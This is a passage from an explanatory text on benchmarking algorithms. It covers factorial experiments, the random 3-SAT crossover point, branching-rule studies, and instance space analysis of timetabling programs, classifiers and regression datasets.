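Finally, the feature has to be related to difficulty, which the evaluator can check by trying to predict performance from it. Nikolikj and colleagues kept 30 of 64 landscape features and trained a model to predict how close an algorithm would come to the optimum on variants of 24 functions. In each of five rounds, they held back one variant of every function for testing. On three functions, the algorithm reached its target every time and the model's predictions were within 15%. The algorithm was equally successful on five others, but the predictions were always off by more than 15%, so the features and the model did not explain its success on those five.

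Software can shorten a long list of candidate properties. But a property that predicts difficulty on one test suite may not predict it on another, and even one that predicts it consistently may not be the cause. For example, universities with crowded rooms may also have the most courses, in which case researchers cannot tell from existing timetables which property makes timetabling difficult.

### Factorial experiments

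To separate such causes, Hooker recommended in 1995 that researchers generate instances in a controlled way. One method he described is the factorial design:

1. List the factors that might affect performance, such as the number of courses and the crowding of the rooms.
2. Choose two or more levels for each factor. They need not be numbers, since a factor may also be a type of structure.
3. Generate a sizable set of instances for every combination of levels.
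4. Run the algorithm on all of them and average its performance within each combination.
5. Test whether changing one factor affects performance while the others stay fixed, and whether the effect depends on the levels of the others. Statisticians call such a dependence an interaction.

Hooker gives the existence of a solution as an example of a factor in controlled experiments. Whoever generates an instance can control this factor by building a solution into it, although a user could not measure it on a new instance. The algorithm's settings can also be factors, which avoids the argument over how much tuning is fair.

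Here is an invented example with two factors at two levels each. Greedy is the program that places lectures one at a time and never moves them. Repair starts from a complete timetable and swaps lectures to remove clashes. Each program runs on the same 100 instances per combination and solves this percentage of them:

| Instances | Greedy | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Few courses, roomy | 90 | 80 |
| Few courses, crowded | 80 | 70 |
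| Many courses, roomy | 85 | 75 |
| Many courses, crowded | 35 | 65 |
| Mean | 72.5 | 72.5 |

Crowding lowers Repair's solve rate by 10 points however many courses there are. It lowers Greedy's by 10 points when there are few courses and by 50 when there are many, so Greedy's interaction is −50 − (−10) = −40 points. Without the interaction, Greedy would lose 10 points to crowding and 5 to having many courses, so it would solve 75% of the crowded instances with many courses and lead Repair by 10 points there too. Because of the interaction, it trails Repair by 30 points instead.

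An evaluator who began with small, roomy universities and changed one factor at a time would never test the last combination. Greedy leads by 10 points in the other three, so the evaluator would recommend it for every university.

Interactions require more data than simple effects because they are calculated from four averages, each with its own chance variation. With 100 instances per combination, the standard error of Greedy's interaction (the typical size of its random error) is about 8 points, so −40 is clear evidence. With 10 instances, the standard error would be about 25 points, and −40 could easily be luck. The number of combinations also grows quickly as factors are added. Six factors at three levels each give 729 combinations, or 72,900 instances at 100 per combination, so a full design is practical only for a few factors.

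### The satisfiability experiments

Researchers have studied the link between features and difficulty especially closely for the satisfiability problem. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "a or b", "not-a or b", "a or not-b" and "not-a or not-b", because each of the four possible assignments makes one of them false. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, too many to try one by one even for n = 100.

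A common type of solver searches through partial assignments instead:

1. It picks a variable and gives it a value.
2. It deletes the clauses that are now true and removes the terms that are now false from the rest.
3. If a clause has only one term left, that term has to be true, so the solver fixes it and returns to step 2.
4. If a clause loses its last term, the solver goes back and tries the other value of an earlier variable.
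5. Otherwise it picks another variable, until no clauses remain or it has ruled out every possibility.

The choices form a tree, and the size of the tree measures the difficulty of the instance for that solver.

In 1991, Cheeseman and colleagues proposed that the hard instances of many such problems lie around a critical value of some parameter. For colouring random graphs with three colours, with the trivial parts removed, the critical value was about 5.4 lines per point. They saw a similar pattern in satisfiability, but found no way to make hard instances except by translating them from colouring problems. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that random formulas can be hard too if the researcher chooses the right distribution and parameter values.

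Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, used the same method on a much larger scale. To make a clause, a program picks three different variables at random and negates each with probability one half. The parameter is the ratio of clauses to variables. They used a factorial design with two factors, varying the number of variables from 20 to 260 and the ratio from 3.5 to 5.5, and generated 1,000 formulas for each of the 273 combinations.

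With 200 variables, nearly all formulas have a solution at low ratios of clauses to variables and almost none do at high ratios, with the change occurring over a narrow range. The search is longest in that range, near the crossover point, where half of the formulas have a solution. Below the crossover, there are few clauses and many solutions, so the solver soon finds one. Well above it, contradictions appear early, and the solver can discard large parts of the search tree. Near the crossover, there are few solutions but many partial assignments that lead to contradictions only late in the search. The hardest formulas Crawford and Auton found in the easy region below the crossover were many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable formulas near it.

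Gent and Walsh (1996) also found that typical formulas are hardest around the transition. But in several classes of random formulas, they found other regions where most formulas are easy and a few are extraordinarily hard. The median doesn't reflect these few cases, and the mean depends on whether the sample includes one.

For larger formulas, the halfway point settles down. It lies at about 91 clauses for 20 variables, a ratio of 4.55, and at about 854 clauses for 200 variables, a ratio of 4.27. The best fit that Crawford and Auton found for v variables was

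ratio = 4.258 + 58.26 × v^(−5/3).

At 200 variables the second term is below 0.01. The transition also becomes sharper with more variables. Larrabee and Tsuji (1992), in *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas*, reported that adding variables raises the share of satisfiable formulas when the ratio is below 4.2 and lowers it when the ratio is above. They saw a nearly constant share of about 68% at 4.2 between 50 and 170 variables. Crawford and Auton tested a wider range and found a higher share for both smaller and larger formulas.

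The average number of solutions can also be misleading. A random clause of three terms is false for one assignment in eight, so a formula with 200 variables and 854 clauses has 2²⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁸⁵⁴ solutions on average, or about 48 billion. But half of these formulas have no solutions, so a minority with enormous numbers of solutions accounts for the average.

### Limits of the critical ratio

The ratio is easy to understand and quick to compute before the solver runs, and for random formulas it is closely related to difficulty. But Crawford and Auton warn against applying their critical value to formulas from other sources, such as scheduling problems written as clauses. Those formulas may also have a critical ratio, but it is probably different.

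Hooker adds that practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty. The structures that make them easier or harder may be very rare among random formulas. If a structure occurs in one random formula in a million, an experiment with 1,000 formulas has a 0.1% chance of including it. This may be why other properties seem not to matter in the many experiments where nearly every random formula at the critical ratio is hard. Hooker concludes that researchers have to build these structures into their instances, or experiments may never show the structures' effect.

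The number of solutions is one such property. In ordinary random formulas it falls as the ratio rises, so an experiment that varies the ratio also changes the number of solutions. Cheeseman and colleagues generated formulas with at least one guaranteed solution, and the peak in difficulty remained. Žnidarič fixed the number at exactly one in *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances*, and the peak disappeared. Instead, several solvers took steadily longer as the ratio fell. When a formula has few clauses, a solver meets few contradictions that would narrow its search for the single solution. Ordinary formulas with few clauses must therefore be easy because they have many solutions.

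### Testing explanations of a branching rule

An experimenter can also hold the instances fixed and vary one part of the algorithm. In *Branching Rules for Satisfiability*, Hooker and Vinay (1995) varied the branching rule, which determines which variable a solver sets next and which value it tries first. They put nine rules into the same plain solver and ran each on the same 152 instances from a public library, sorted into 11 classes. Faster solvers existed, but they differed in so many ways that nobody could tell which part made them fast.

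The study set out to explain the success of the Jeroslow-Wang rule. For a term L, which is a variable or its negation, let

J(L) = Σ 2^(−n), summed over the clauses that contain L,

where n is the number of terms in the clause. If L occurs in one clause of two terms and one of three, J(L) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The rule makes the term with the highest J true first, which favours terms that occur in many short clauses.

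The inventors of the rule reasoned that it steers the solver towards a branch that probably contains a solution, because a clause of n terms rules out a share 2^(−n) of all assignments and making L true removes the clauses that contain L. Hooker and Vinay called this explanation the Satisfaction Hypothesis. From it they predicted that J(L) − J(not-L) would be a better guide than J(L) alone, since making L true also shortens the clauses that contain not-L. They also predicted that a reverse rule that maximises J(not-L) would do badly, perhaps worse than random choice.

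The table gives the mean running times in seconds for three classes, with runs that reached the two-hour limit counted as two hours:

| Rule | Quantity it maximises | aim100 (21 instances) | jnh (48 instances) | ii8 (11 instances) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 4,787 | 23.44 | 0.6 |
| Jeroslow-Wang | J(L) | 461 | 0.76 | 2,001 |
| First-order | J(L) − J(not-L) | 4,378 | 11.63 | 3,399 |
| Reverse | J(not-L) | 414 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
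| Two-sided | J(x) + J(not-x) | 183 | 0.39 | 1,920 |

Both predictions failed. The supposedly better first-order rule was slower than Jeroslow-Wang in 9 of the 11 classes, and significantly slower in 6. The reverse rule did about as well as Jeroslow-Wang in 8 classes and beat random choice in 9. The hypothesis also did not explain why Jeroslow-Wang helps on unsatisfiable instances, where no branch contains a solution.

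A still more accurate estimate of the chance of a solution did not help either. It needed so much calculation at each step that comparing running times would have been unfair, so Hooker and Vinay compared the sizes of the search trees in the five classes where the rule using it always finished. Jeroslow-Wang's trees were about the same size or smaller in four of them. Hooker concludes from this work that experimenters should measure what their explanation predicts, which here was the size of the tree.

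The rival explanation, the Simplification Hypothesis, was that a good rule produces simpler subproblems. With n variables, a solver can stop after one branch at no more than n − 1 points in the tree. Most searches visit far more points than that, so the solver has to work through both branches at most of them, and it saves time if both are small. This explains the success of the reverse rule, which picks the same variable as Jeroslow-Wang but tries its two values in the opposite order. It also suggests judging a variable by both of its values together, which led to the two-sided rule. That rule was faster than Jeroslow-Wang in 10 of the 11 classes, significantly so in 5.

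The support for this hypothesis is weaker than the evidence against the other. Hooker and Vinay modelled how clauses shrink as the solver fixes variables, and their model scores a term by J(not-L) − J(L). The scores for a variable's two values add up to the same total for every variable, so the model by itself does not favour any variable. They obtained the two-sided rule by dropping the negative part, as they had done earlier when they tried to justify Jeroslow-Wang. The idea of simplification therefore led to a successful new rule, but the model does not strictly imply that rule.

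The results also depended on the type of instance. Of the 80 interactions between rule and class, 32 were statistically significant. On the ii8 instances, which come from a learning problem, random choice took 0.6 seconds on average and Jeroslow-Wang took 2,001 seconds. Three runs at the two-hour limit could produce an average of about that size. Difficulty within a class often varied by a factor of 1,000 or more, so Hooker and Vinay based their significance tests on ranks, which extreme times cannot dominate. They acknowledge that the library may be a biased sample. Because they did not vary the properties of the instances one by one, they could not determine which property made a rule succeed in one class and fail in another.

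### Causes and artificial instances

A controlled experiment can show what caused a difference. Hooker and Vinay's solvers differed only in the branching rule, so the rule must have caused the differences in their search trees. In the timetabling example, the sets differ systematically only in the levels of the two factors, so crowding must have caused Greedy's drop from 85% to 35%. We could not establish this from real timetables if crowded universities also had more part-time staff.

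The drawback is that the instances are artificial. Hooker accepts this and says they will often be deliberately atypical. Crawford and Auton defend random formulas as practical, since they needed several million. They also suggest that once a solver has exploited all the regularities of a real problem, what remains requires search and presumably looks random, though they concede that no solver is likely to exploit every regularity. The wide variation among practical problems with the same ratio suggests that the remaining structure matters a great deal.

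A factorial experiment also doesn't measure how common each combination is, so users still have to supply their own weights. A ministry with no large, crowded universities can ignore the combination in which Greedy fails. Hooker would keep benchmarks for judging finished products and use controlled experiments for research, where the aim is to understand an algorithm.

An evaluator can keep some of the realism by taking real instances and altering one property. The simplest version alters a property that should not affect performance. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues list such tests among the purposes of benchmarking, for example checking whether an optimiser performs equally well after a rotation of the search space. Similarly, a timetabling program should do as well when the same courses arrive in a different order. The evaluator can then change a property that should matter, for example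 by removing rooms from a real university's timetabling problem one at a time until the program fails. Removing a room may also change other properties, since it may be the only room large enough for some lecture, so the evaluator should measure those properties before and after each change.

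## Mapping where an algorithm is strong and weak

A factorial experiment suits researchers who can generate their own instances and want to vary only a few properties. Others already have results on thousands of instances from several sources, and dozens of features that might matter. Instance space analysis suits them, because its two-dimensional map of the instances shows where each algorithm does well. The procedure that Smith-Miles and Muñoz teach can be broken down into seven steps:

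1. Collect the features of every instance and the result of every algorithm on it.
2. Decide which results count as good.
3. Select a few features that are closely related to the results.
4. Project the instances from those features onto two dimensions.
5. Estimate the boundary of the region in which instances could exist.
6. Train a model for each algorithm that predicts, from an instance's position on the map, whether the algorithm will do well on it.
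7. Draw each algorithm's footprint, the region where the evidence shows it performing well.

Software carries out every step after the first. Muñoz's *InstanceSpace* (2026) provides a MATLAB version, and *instancespace* (2025) describes one in Python. The University of Melbourne's MATILDA website runs the analysis online and lets users download data from earlier studies, including Smith-Miles and Muñoz's timetabling study.

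### The timetabling data

The study uses a problem from a 2007 international competition. *Algorithm selection and instance space analysis for curriculum-based course timetabling* (De Coster, Musliu and colleagues, 2021) summarises the rules. A timetable must not put two lectures in one room at the same time, hold a course in a period when it is unavailable, or schedule lectures at the same time if they share a teacher or curriculum. It may break other rules but receives penalty points for doing so: 1 for each student without a seat, 5 for each day a course falls short of its minimum number of teaching days, 2 for each lecture isolated from the rest of its curriculum that day, and 1 for each extra room a course uses. A timetable that leaves ten students without seats, teaches one course on one day too few and isolates three lectures receives 10 + 5 + 6 = 21 points.

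Smith-Miles and Muñoz compare two of the strongest programs from the competition. SACP combines simulated annealing with constraint propagation. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a timetable and accepts some that make it worse, but fewer as the run goes on. Constraint propagation determines which options each decision rules out for the remaining lectures. TSCS uses tabu search, which repeatedly moves to a good neighbouring timetable but forbids reversing recent moves. A run's score is the number of conflicts in the best timetable it finds, so lower is better.

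The 8,199 instances come from three sources. The University of Udine supplied 21 real ones for the competition, and a random generator produced 4,492. Smith-Miles and a colleague had made the other 3,686 by adjusting that generator until its instances looked more like real ones and separated the two programs better. The results are:

| Source | SACP better | TSCS better | Tied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
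| Random | 475 | 957 | 3,060 | 4,492 |
| Real-world-like | 1,613 | 1,442 | 631 | 3,686 |
| Udine | 8 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| All | 2,096 | 2,409 | 3,694 | 8,199 |
| Share of all | 25.6% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 100% |

When the results are split by source, TSCS wins twice as many random instances as SACP, but SACP leads on the real-world-like ones. A standard report would leave out this difference and give only the last row, where the programs look about equal, with TSCS slightly ahead.

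The overall lead therefore depends on the mix. TSCS is 10.7 percentage points ahead on random instances and 4.6 points behind on real-world-like ones. If r is the share of random instances in a mix of these two sources, TSCS leads by

10.7r − 4.6(1 − r) = 15.3r − 4.6 points.

TSCS and SACP have the same average score when the proportion of random instances, r, is 0.30. Random instances make up 55% of the two generated sets, so TSCS has the higher average. With 20% random instances, SACP would lead by about 1.6 points.

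The share of ties also depends on the mix of instances. The programs tie on 68% of the random instances but only 17% of the real-world-like ones, partly because the second set was designed to reveal differences between them.

The split table does not help a university choose a program, because the university's timetable comes from neither generator. Its staff need properties they can measure on their own data.

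### Defining good performance

An evaluator can define good performance in absolute terms, such as a classifier with at least 80% accuracy, or relative to the best algorithm on the same instance. For a result y that should be as low as possible, the relative rule is

y / y_best − 1 ≤ ε,

where y_best is the lowest result any algorithm achieved on that instance and ε is the margin allowed. With ε = 0.05, a timetable with 104 conflicts is good if the best has 100. A timetable with 2 conflicts is not good if the best has 1, although the difference is only one conflict.

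In the timetabling study ε is 0, so a program counts as good on an instance only if it wins or ties. SACP is good on 70.6% of the instances and TSCS on 74.4%. A program that produces an excellent timetable but narrowly loses does not count as good. Smith-Miles and Muñoz call the choice of definition somewhat arbitrary and acknowledge that it strongly affects the results.

A later study of the same problem shows how much the results can depend on the performance measure. De Coster and colleagues compared four programs, two of which can prove that a timetable is optimal and then stop. On many easy instances, all four find equally good timetables, so they tie if only quality is measured. When running time is also measured, the two that can stop early do best on most of these instances.

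### From 32 features to seven

Smith-Miles and Muñoz used 32 features to describe each timetabling instance. Three measure size, and two come from DSATUR, a quick method for colouring graphs. Another 21 describe graphs of the conflicts between courses. The last six are specific to timetabling, such as slack, which is the total number of seats in all rooms minus the number that all courses require.

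Features of this kind can be reused across problems. *Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem* (2025) applied instance space analysis to finding the largest group of points in a graph that are all connected to one another. The paper used 35 features, 33 of which apply to graphs in general.

Before comparing features, the software limits extreme values. It calculates the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values, and moves any value more than five times that range from the median to that limit. It then applies a Box-Cox transformation to reduce skew. One form of this transformation is a logarithm, which spaces 10, 100 and 1,000 evenly. Finally, it rescales every feature and every algorithm's results to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without this rescaling, slack, which can reach hundreds of seats,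 would far outweigh a density between 0 and 1.

The software selects features in two stages. First it measures how strongly each feature correlates with each algorithm's results. It keeps the most strongly correlated feature for each algorithm, along with any other whose correlation is at least 0.3 in either direction. Then it groups similar features and chooses one from each group. It tests a combination of features by projecting the instances onto a temporary map and measuring how well a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) can predict good performance from their positions. According to the documentation on PyPI's *Instance Space Analysis* page, the software tries every combination if there are fewer than 1,000, and otherwise searches among them with a genetic algorithm. Seven groups of three features, for example, would give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations and require the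 genetic algorithm. The developers recommend using no more than ten features.

Selecting features by their link to performance matters because instances can be alike in ways that don't affect an algorithm, or differ in ways that nobody measured. *Graph Instance Landscapes* (2026) grouped graphs by their features and ran four shortest-path algorithms on them. In some cases, graphs made with different generator settings fell into one group, but the algorithms' running times on them still differed.

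Correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so using it as a filter can remove useful features. If a program does badly at middling values of a feature and well at both ends, the correlation may be close to zero and the feature may be dropped. A feature can also correlate with the results of two programs because it makes timetabling harder for both, without helping to predict which will do better. To address this second problem, De Coster and colleagues also picked, for each pair of programs, the feature most strongly correlated with the difference between their scores. They made ten picks from 1,857 features, one for each of the four programs and one for each of the six pairs, and ended up with seven different features.

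### Projecting onto two dimensions

In the timetabling study of Smith-Miles and Muñoz seven features also remain, so each instance is a list of seven numbers. The map needs two, z₁ and z₂, and each is a weighted sum of the seven. Let F be the table of features with one column per instance, Y the table of results, and A a table of weights with two rows and seven columns. The positions on the map are then

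Z = AF.

The aim is to choose weights that make features and results change steadily across the map. Slack, for instance, might rise from the bottom edge to the top, while conflicts fall in the same direction. Someone looking at the map could then see which features go with good results. To measure how steady the trends are, the method estimates every feature and every algorithm's results from the position alone, using linear formulas:

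estimated features = BZ, estimated results = CZ.

It searches for the tables A, B and C that minimise the total error of these estimates,

‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², with Z = AF,

where the double bars with the 2 stand for the sum of all squared entries. Seven features and two programs make nine linear fits, and the objective is the sum of their squared errors.

A smaller case shows what the second term does. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, one program whose result always equals the first feature, and only one axis. The features and the result each have a variance of 1, so a fit that explains nothing has an average squared error of 1.

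| Axis | Error, feature 1 | Error, feature 2 | Error, result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal mix of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Principal component analysis, a common way to reduce the number of dimensions, would use only the features. By that measure all three axes are equally good, because each leaves a total error of 1 on the two features. Including the error on the result makes feature 1, the one that affects the program's performance, the best axis. In the timetabling study, only two of the nine fits are to results, so the layout of the map still depends mostly on the features.

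The best solution is not unique. If we rotate or stretch the map and adjust B and C to match, the error stays the same. The software therefore runs a numerical search from 30 random starting points and keeps the solution in which distances on the map correlate best with distances between the original lists of features. "Top" and "left" have no meaning in themselves, and a reader has to work it out from the weights. For timetabling, these are:

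| Feature | Weight in z₁ | Weight in z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Colour sum | −0.98 | 0.30 |
| Teacher conflicts per course | 0.90 | −0.26 |
| Suitable rooms per course | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Courses | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Lectures | −0.46 | 0.06 |
| Rooms | −0.67 | 0.32 |
| Slack | 0.67 | 1.07 |

DSATUR gives each course a numbered colour so that no two conflicting courses share one, and the colour sum is the total of those numbers. An instance that is average in every feature lies at (0, 0). Raising its slack to one standard deviation above average moves it to (0.67, 1.07), and doing the same for the number of suitable rooms per course then moves it to (1.39, 2.21). Instances with high slack and many suitable rooms per course therefore lie towards the top. Large instances lie towards the left, because lectures, rooms and the colour sum have negative weights in z₁.

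Reducing seven numbers to two loses information, so different instances can land on the same spot. An instance whose only unusual feature is a number of suitable rooms 0.94 standard deviations above average lies at (0.68, 1.07), almost exactly on top of the instance with extra slack. A program's success in that part of the map could come from either property. In *ISA3*, Simpson, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) extended the method to three dimensions. When they applied it to programs that detect anomalies in data, they found regions of strength for some programs that had seemed weak.

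### Estimating the boundary

The collected instances cover only part of the map. To judge how much of the rest could hold instances, Smith-Miles and Muñoz estimate an outer boundary:

1. They take the lowest and highest value of each feature and form every combination of these extremes. Seven features give 2⁷ = 128 combinations.
2. They discard combinations that the correlations between features make implausible. If instances with more courses nearly always have more lectures, the 64 combinations that pair the most courses with the fewest lectures, or the reverse, drop out.
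3. They project the remaining combinations onto the map and draw the smallest outline around them that has no dents.

Some features have limits known from theory, such as graph density, which must lie between 0 and 1. For the others, the method uses the smallest and largest values in the data, so one unusual university can move the boundary.

When Smith-Miles and Muñoz coloured the timetabling map by source, the Udine instances were far from the random ones. The real-world-like instances were closer to the Udine instances, as their makers had intended.

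### Predicting performance from position

The software next trains a support vector machine for each program. This model draws a dividing line, usually a curved one, between the instances on which the program did well and those on which it did not, using only z₁ and z₂ as inputs. To test the model, the software repeatedly holds back some of the instances, trains on the rest and predicts whether the program did well on those held back.

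Three figures describe the predictions. Accuracy is the share that are correct. Precision is the share of "good" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of truly good results that the model predicts. For timetabling they are, in per cent:

| Program | Instances with good results | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACP | 70.6 | 81.0 | 92.5 | 79.6 |
| TSCS | 74.4 | 77.3 | 91.3 | 76.8 |

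Smith-Miles and Muñoz put most weight on precision, which is how often a model is right when it predicts that a program will do well. Their models' precision is above 90%. The assumption that TSCS always does well would be right 74.4% of the time, so the TSCS model's "good" predictions are a clear improvement, but its overall accuracy is less than three percentage points higher than the assumption's.

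The reason is that the models often predict "not good" for instances on which the program does well. The table's figures imply that the TSCS model predicts "not good" for about 3,070 instances, and that TSCS did well on about 1,420 of them, or 46%. For SACP the share is 37%. A prediction of "not good" is therefore weak evidence of poor performance, though a prediction of "good" is reliable. Even a program predicted to be good may not beat the other, because ties count as good.

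The models predict good results for both programs in the lower right of the map, for only SACP along the top edge, and for only TSCS along the bottom edge. They predict good results for neither program in an interior region that contains many of the Udine instances. The software recommends the program that is predicted to do well. If both are, it chooses the one whose model has the higher precision. If neither is, it chooses the program with the best average and flags the instance as having no strong candidate. The recommended program is best or tied for best on 87.7% of the instances.

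The shape of these regions depends partly on the model's settings. The developers warn on PyPI that the Gaussian kernel, a common setting, can produce scattered patches of predicted success that look overfitted. They tend to recommend a polynomial kernel when there are more than 1,000 instances.

### Drawing footprints

A model trained for accuracy over all instances may ignore a small group on which a program behaves unusually. Smith-Miles and Muñoz therefore also draw footprints, which in the timetabling study come directly from the observed results:

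1. Take the positions of all instances on which the program did well.
2. Find clusters where these positions are dense, and discard isolated ones. The number of neighbours required is a twentieth of the number of good instances, but at least 3 and at most 50. With several thousand good instances, as here, it is 50.
3. Draw a tight outline around each cluster. Unlike the outer boundary of the map, this outline can have dents.
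4. Calculate the area, density and purity of the region inside.

Density and purity are defined as

density = (instances inside) / area,
purity = (good instances inside) / (all instances inside).

The software expresses a footprint's area and density as percentages of the values for the whole map. Suppose a map has an area of 10 and holds 1,000 instances, and a footprint with an area of 2 contains 300 of them, 240 of which are good. The footprint's area is 20%. Its density is 150%, because it has 150 instances per unit of area and the map has 100. Its purity is 80%, because 240 of its 300 instances are good. Smith-Miles and Muñoz's pseudocode calculates purity this way, but they also define it in words as the share of all good instances that lie inside the footprint. If the map held 600 good instances, that definition would give 40%.

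They draw a second footprint for the region where each program is best, with ties broken at random. If two of these footprints overlap, the program with the lower purity in the overlap loses that part. If the purities are equal, both keep it. The figures for timetabling are, in per cent:

| Program | Footprint | Area | Density | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACP | Good | 77.3 | 100.5 | 81.5 |
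| TSCS | Good | 80.2 | 103.7 | 82.1 |
| SACP | Best | 36.5 | 89.1 | 74.7 |
| TSCS | Best | 29.6 | 116.1 | 73.0 |

The two "good" footprints are nearly the same size and cover most of the map, which is unsurprising because the programs tie so often. Based on the figures, each program still seems to win or tie on about a third of the instances outside them.

The "best" footprints differ more. SACP's is larger but holds slightly fewer of the instances, about 32.5% against 34.4% for TSCS (area multiplied by density). Smith-Miles and Muñoz conclude that neither program has a substantial advantage of its own. The purities are also modest, at 73% to 75%. If the programs always tied in a region, random tie-breaking would give each a purity of about 50% there, so these values are roughly halfway between that and 100%.

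About a third of the map lies outside both "best" footprints. Smith-Miles and Muñoz attribute this to a lack of instances in some places and mixed results in others. If the two footprints hardly overlap, the area outside them also holds about a third of the instances, so mixed results probably explain most of that area.

The area of a footprint, unlike an average over instances, gives equal weight to every part of the map, including parts where no real university's instance may ever fall. A large footprint therefore shows that a program handles varied instances, but not that it will do well on most instances a user will meet.

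Sometimes the map has no separate regions where different algorithms do best. In a sample analysis in *instancespace*, the "good" footprints of two algorithms each covered roughly the whole map, and both "best" footprints had an area of zero.

### What the map adds to the split table

To find out why the programs perform differently, Smith-Miles and Muñoz coloured the map by each feature in turn and compared the patterns with the results. The number of teacher conflicts per course largely determines whether performance differs. The programs perform about the same where this number is high, in the lower right of the map. The instances there are small, and some are easy for both programs while others are hard for both.

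Where courses have few teacher conflicts, the outcome depends on slack:

| Slack (seats) | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 200 | Both programs do similarly well |
| 200 to 400 | TSCS is best |
| Above 400 | SACP is best |

"Well" here only means relative to the other program, since low slack generally makes an instance harder. A university can calculate both properties from its own data before running either program, but it could not calculate a label such as "random" or "real-world-like" this way.

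The thresholds may not carry over to other collections because they are numbers of seats, and 400 spare seats are a larger share of the total at a small college than at a large university. In the larger collection of De Coster and colleagues, slack ranged from −594,005 to 7,030 seats, so the band from 200 to 400 is a tiny part of the range. Slack may also be a proxy for the number of suitable rooms, since the two point in almost the same direction on the map. An experimenter could separate them by adding seats to rooms that are already large enough for every course, which raises slack without giving any course more suitable rooms.

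The advice is weakest near the real instances. On the 21 from Udine, TSCS won ten and SACP eight. If the programs were equally good, a split at least this uneven among 18 decided cases would occur 81% of the time. De Coster and colleagues note that two of the 21 are identical under the competition's rules. Both programs find good timetables for the Udine instances, and the winning margins are narrow. Results in this region are so mixed that Smith-Miles and Muñoz can recommend neither program there. They consider the Udine instances of limited value for telling the programs apart, although researchers had used them as the standard benchmark.

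De Coster and colleagues found similar results with four programs and 54 more real instances. The competition instances filled only a small region of their map. No program was clearly best in that region, but the best program was easier to identify elsewhere. De Coster and colleagues suggest that researchers may have fitted their programs to the competition instances, because everyone compares results on them. Instances from the University of Erlangen formed a cluster far from the others, and most of the programs found no valid timetable for them. Instances from Udine are therefore a poor guide to what other universities need.

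Some of these findings can be reached without a map. The split table already showed that the lead depends on the source, that the programs usually tie on random instances and that they are nearly even on the Udine instances. A 2011 study of the same data also identified slack and teacher conflicts, using decision trees, which split instances by one feature at a time. Smith-Miles and Muñoz argue that such rules miss patterns that affect only a few instances, and that a person can notice these patterns on a map.

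SACP leads on the real-world-like instances in the split table, but the map shows that this lead does not reliably extend to real timetables. The Udine instances have fewer teacher conflicts per course than those from either generator, and they lie in a part of the map where SACP has no reliable lead.

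## Finding gaps in a test suite and choosing an algorithm for a new instance

A suite can be a poor test because it fills only a small part of the map, as the Udine instances did. To check for this, an evaluator can look at where the instances lie, which areas inside the estimated boundary are empty, and whether the algorithms perform differently on the existing instances. Even a large suite can lack variety. Smith-Miles and Muñoz warn that randomly generated instances typically gather around the centre of a map, with average values for most features.

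### The UCI classification datasets

Machine learning researchers have long compared classifiers on datasets from a repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). In 2018, the developers of instance space analysis examined whether these datasets are varied enough. They ran ten common classifiers, with default settings, on 235 datasets, 210 of them from UCI. They counted a classifier as doing well on a dataset if it mislabelled less than 20% of the cases.

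They chose features partly by controlled experiment. They used earlier research to list 12 conditions that affect how hard classification is, such as missing values, redundant columns and classes of very unequal size. They then altered datasets to strengthen or weaken one condition at a time and checked which of 509 candidate features changed. For example, they made classes easier to separate by fitting a flat boundary through the data and relabelling the points so that each side held a single class. Testing 509 features against 12 conditions required 6,108 tests. About 61 of these would succeed by chance at a significance level of 1%, so they set a much stricter level.

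They added features from earlier work, then removed any that overlapped or had little to do with error rates, which left ten. Most classifiers made more errors when many points lay on the boundary between classes, or when a rule that applies a single test to each case did badly. The number of columns had no clear link to difficulty, but it seemed to affect which classifier was best more than any other property did.

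The classifiers' footprints overlapped heavily. The largest, for J48, which builds decision trees, covered 63.7% of the map's area, and the smallest, for quadratic discriminant analysis, covered 8.5%. Most of the classifiers did well on the datasets in over half of the map. Even very different methods, such as random forests and nearest neighbours (which labels a case by looking at similar ones), did well and badly in much the same parts of the map. A ranking based on these datasets therefore gives little guidance on when to prefer one method to another.

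Some regions contained too few datasets to support any conclusion. For example, only J48 did well on one isolated dataset, and all ten classifiers did badly on the datasets nearest to it. The isolated dataset could lie at the edge of a region where J48 is strong, or J48 could have done well on it by chance.

The researchers give three possible reasons for the similar footprints. The classifiers may be very similar at their default settings, the datasets may not bring out their differences, or the ten features may miss what distinguishes the datasets. Adding datasets from another repository, OpenML, would have helped only a little. When the researchers placed 247 OpenML datasets of similar size on the map, most fell in areas that were already covered, although some filled an empty corner.

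### Regression datasets

Muñoz, Yan and colleagues, in *An Instance Space Analysis of Regression Problems*, studied algorithms that predict a number, such as a price, instead of a class. They ran 14 algorithms on 4,855 datasets. Only 246 of these came from public repositories. Another 4,310 came from mathematical functions for testing optimisation algorithms, and 299 came from time series. The measure of error was

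error = Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / Σ |yᵢ − ȳ|,

where yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the mean of the true values. An error of 0 means perfect predictions, and an error of 1 means that the algorithm did no better than someone who always guesses the mean. A result counted as good if its error was within 5% of the lowest that any algorithm achieved on that dataset.

The repository datasets covered only a small area of the map. The datasets from mathematical functions were mostly on the right and the time series mostly on the left. All four corners still had few datasets.

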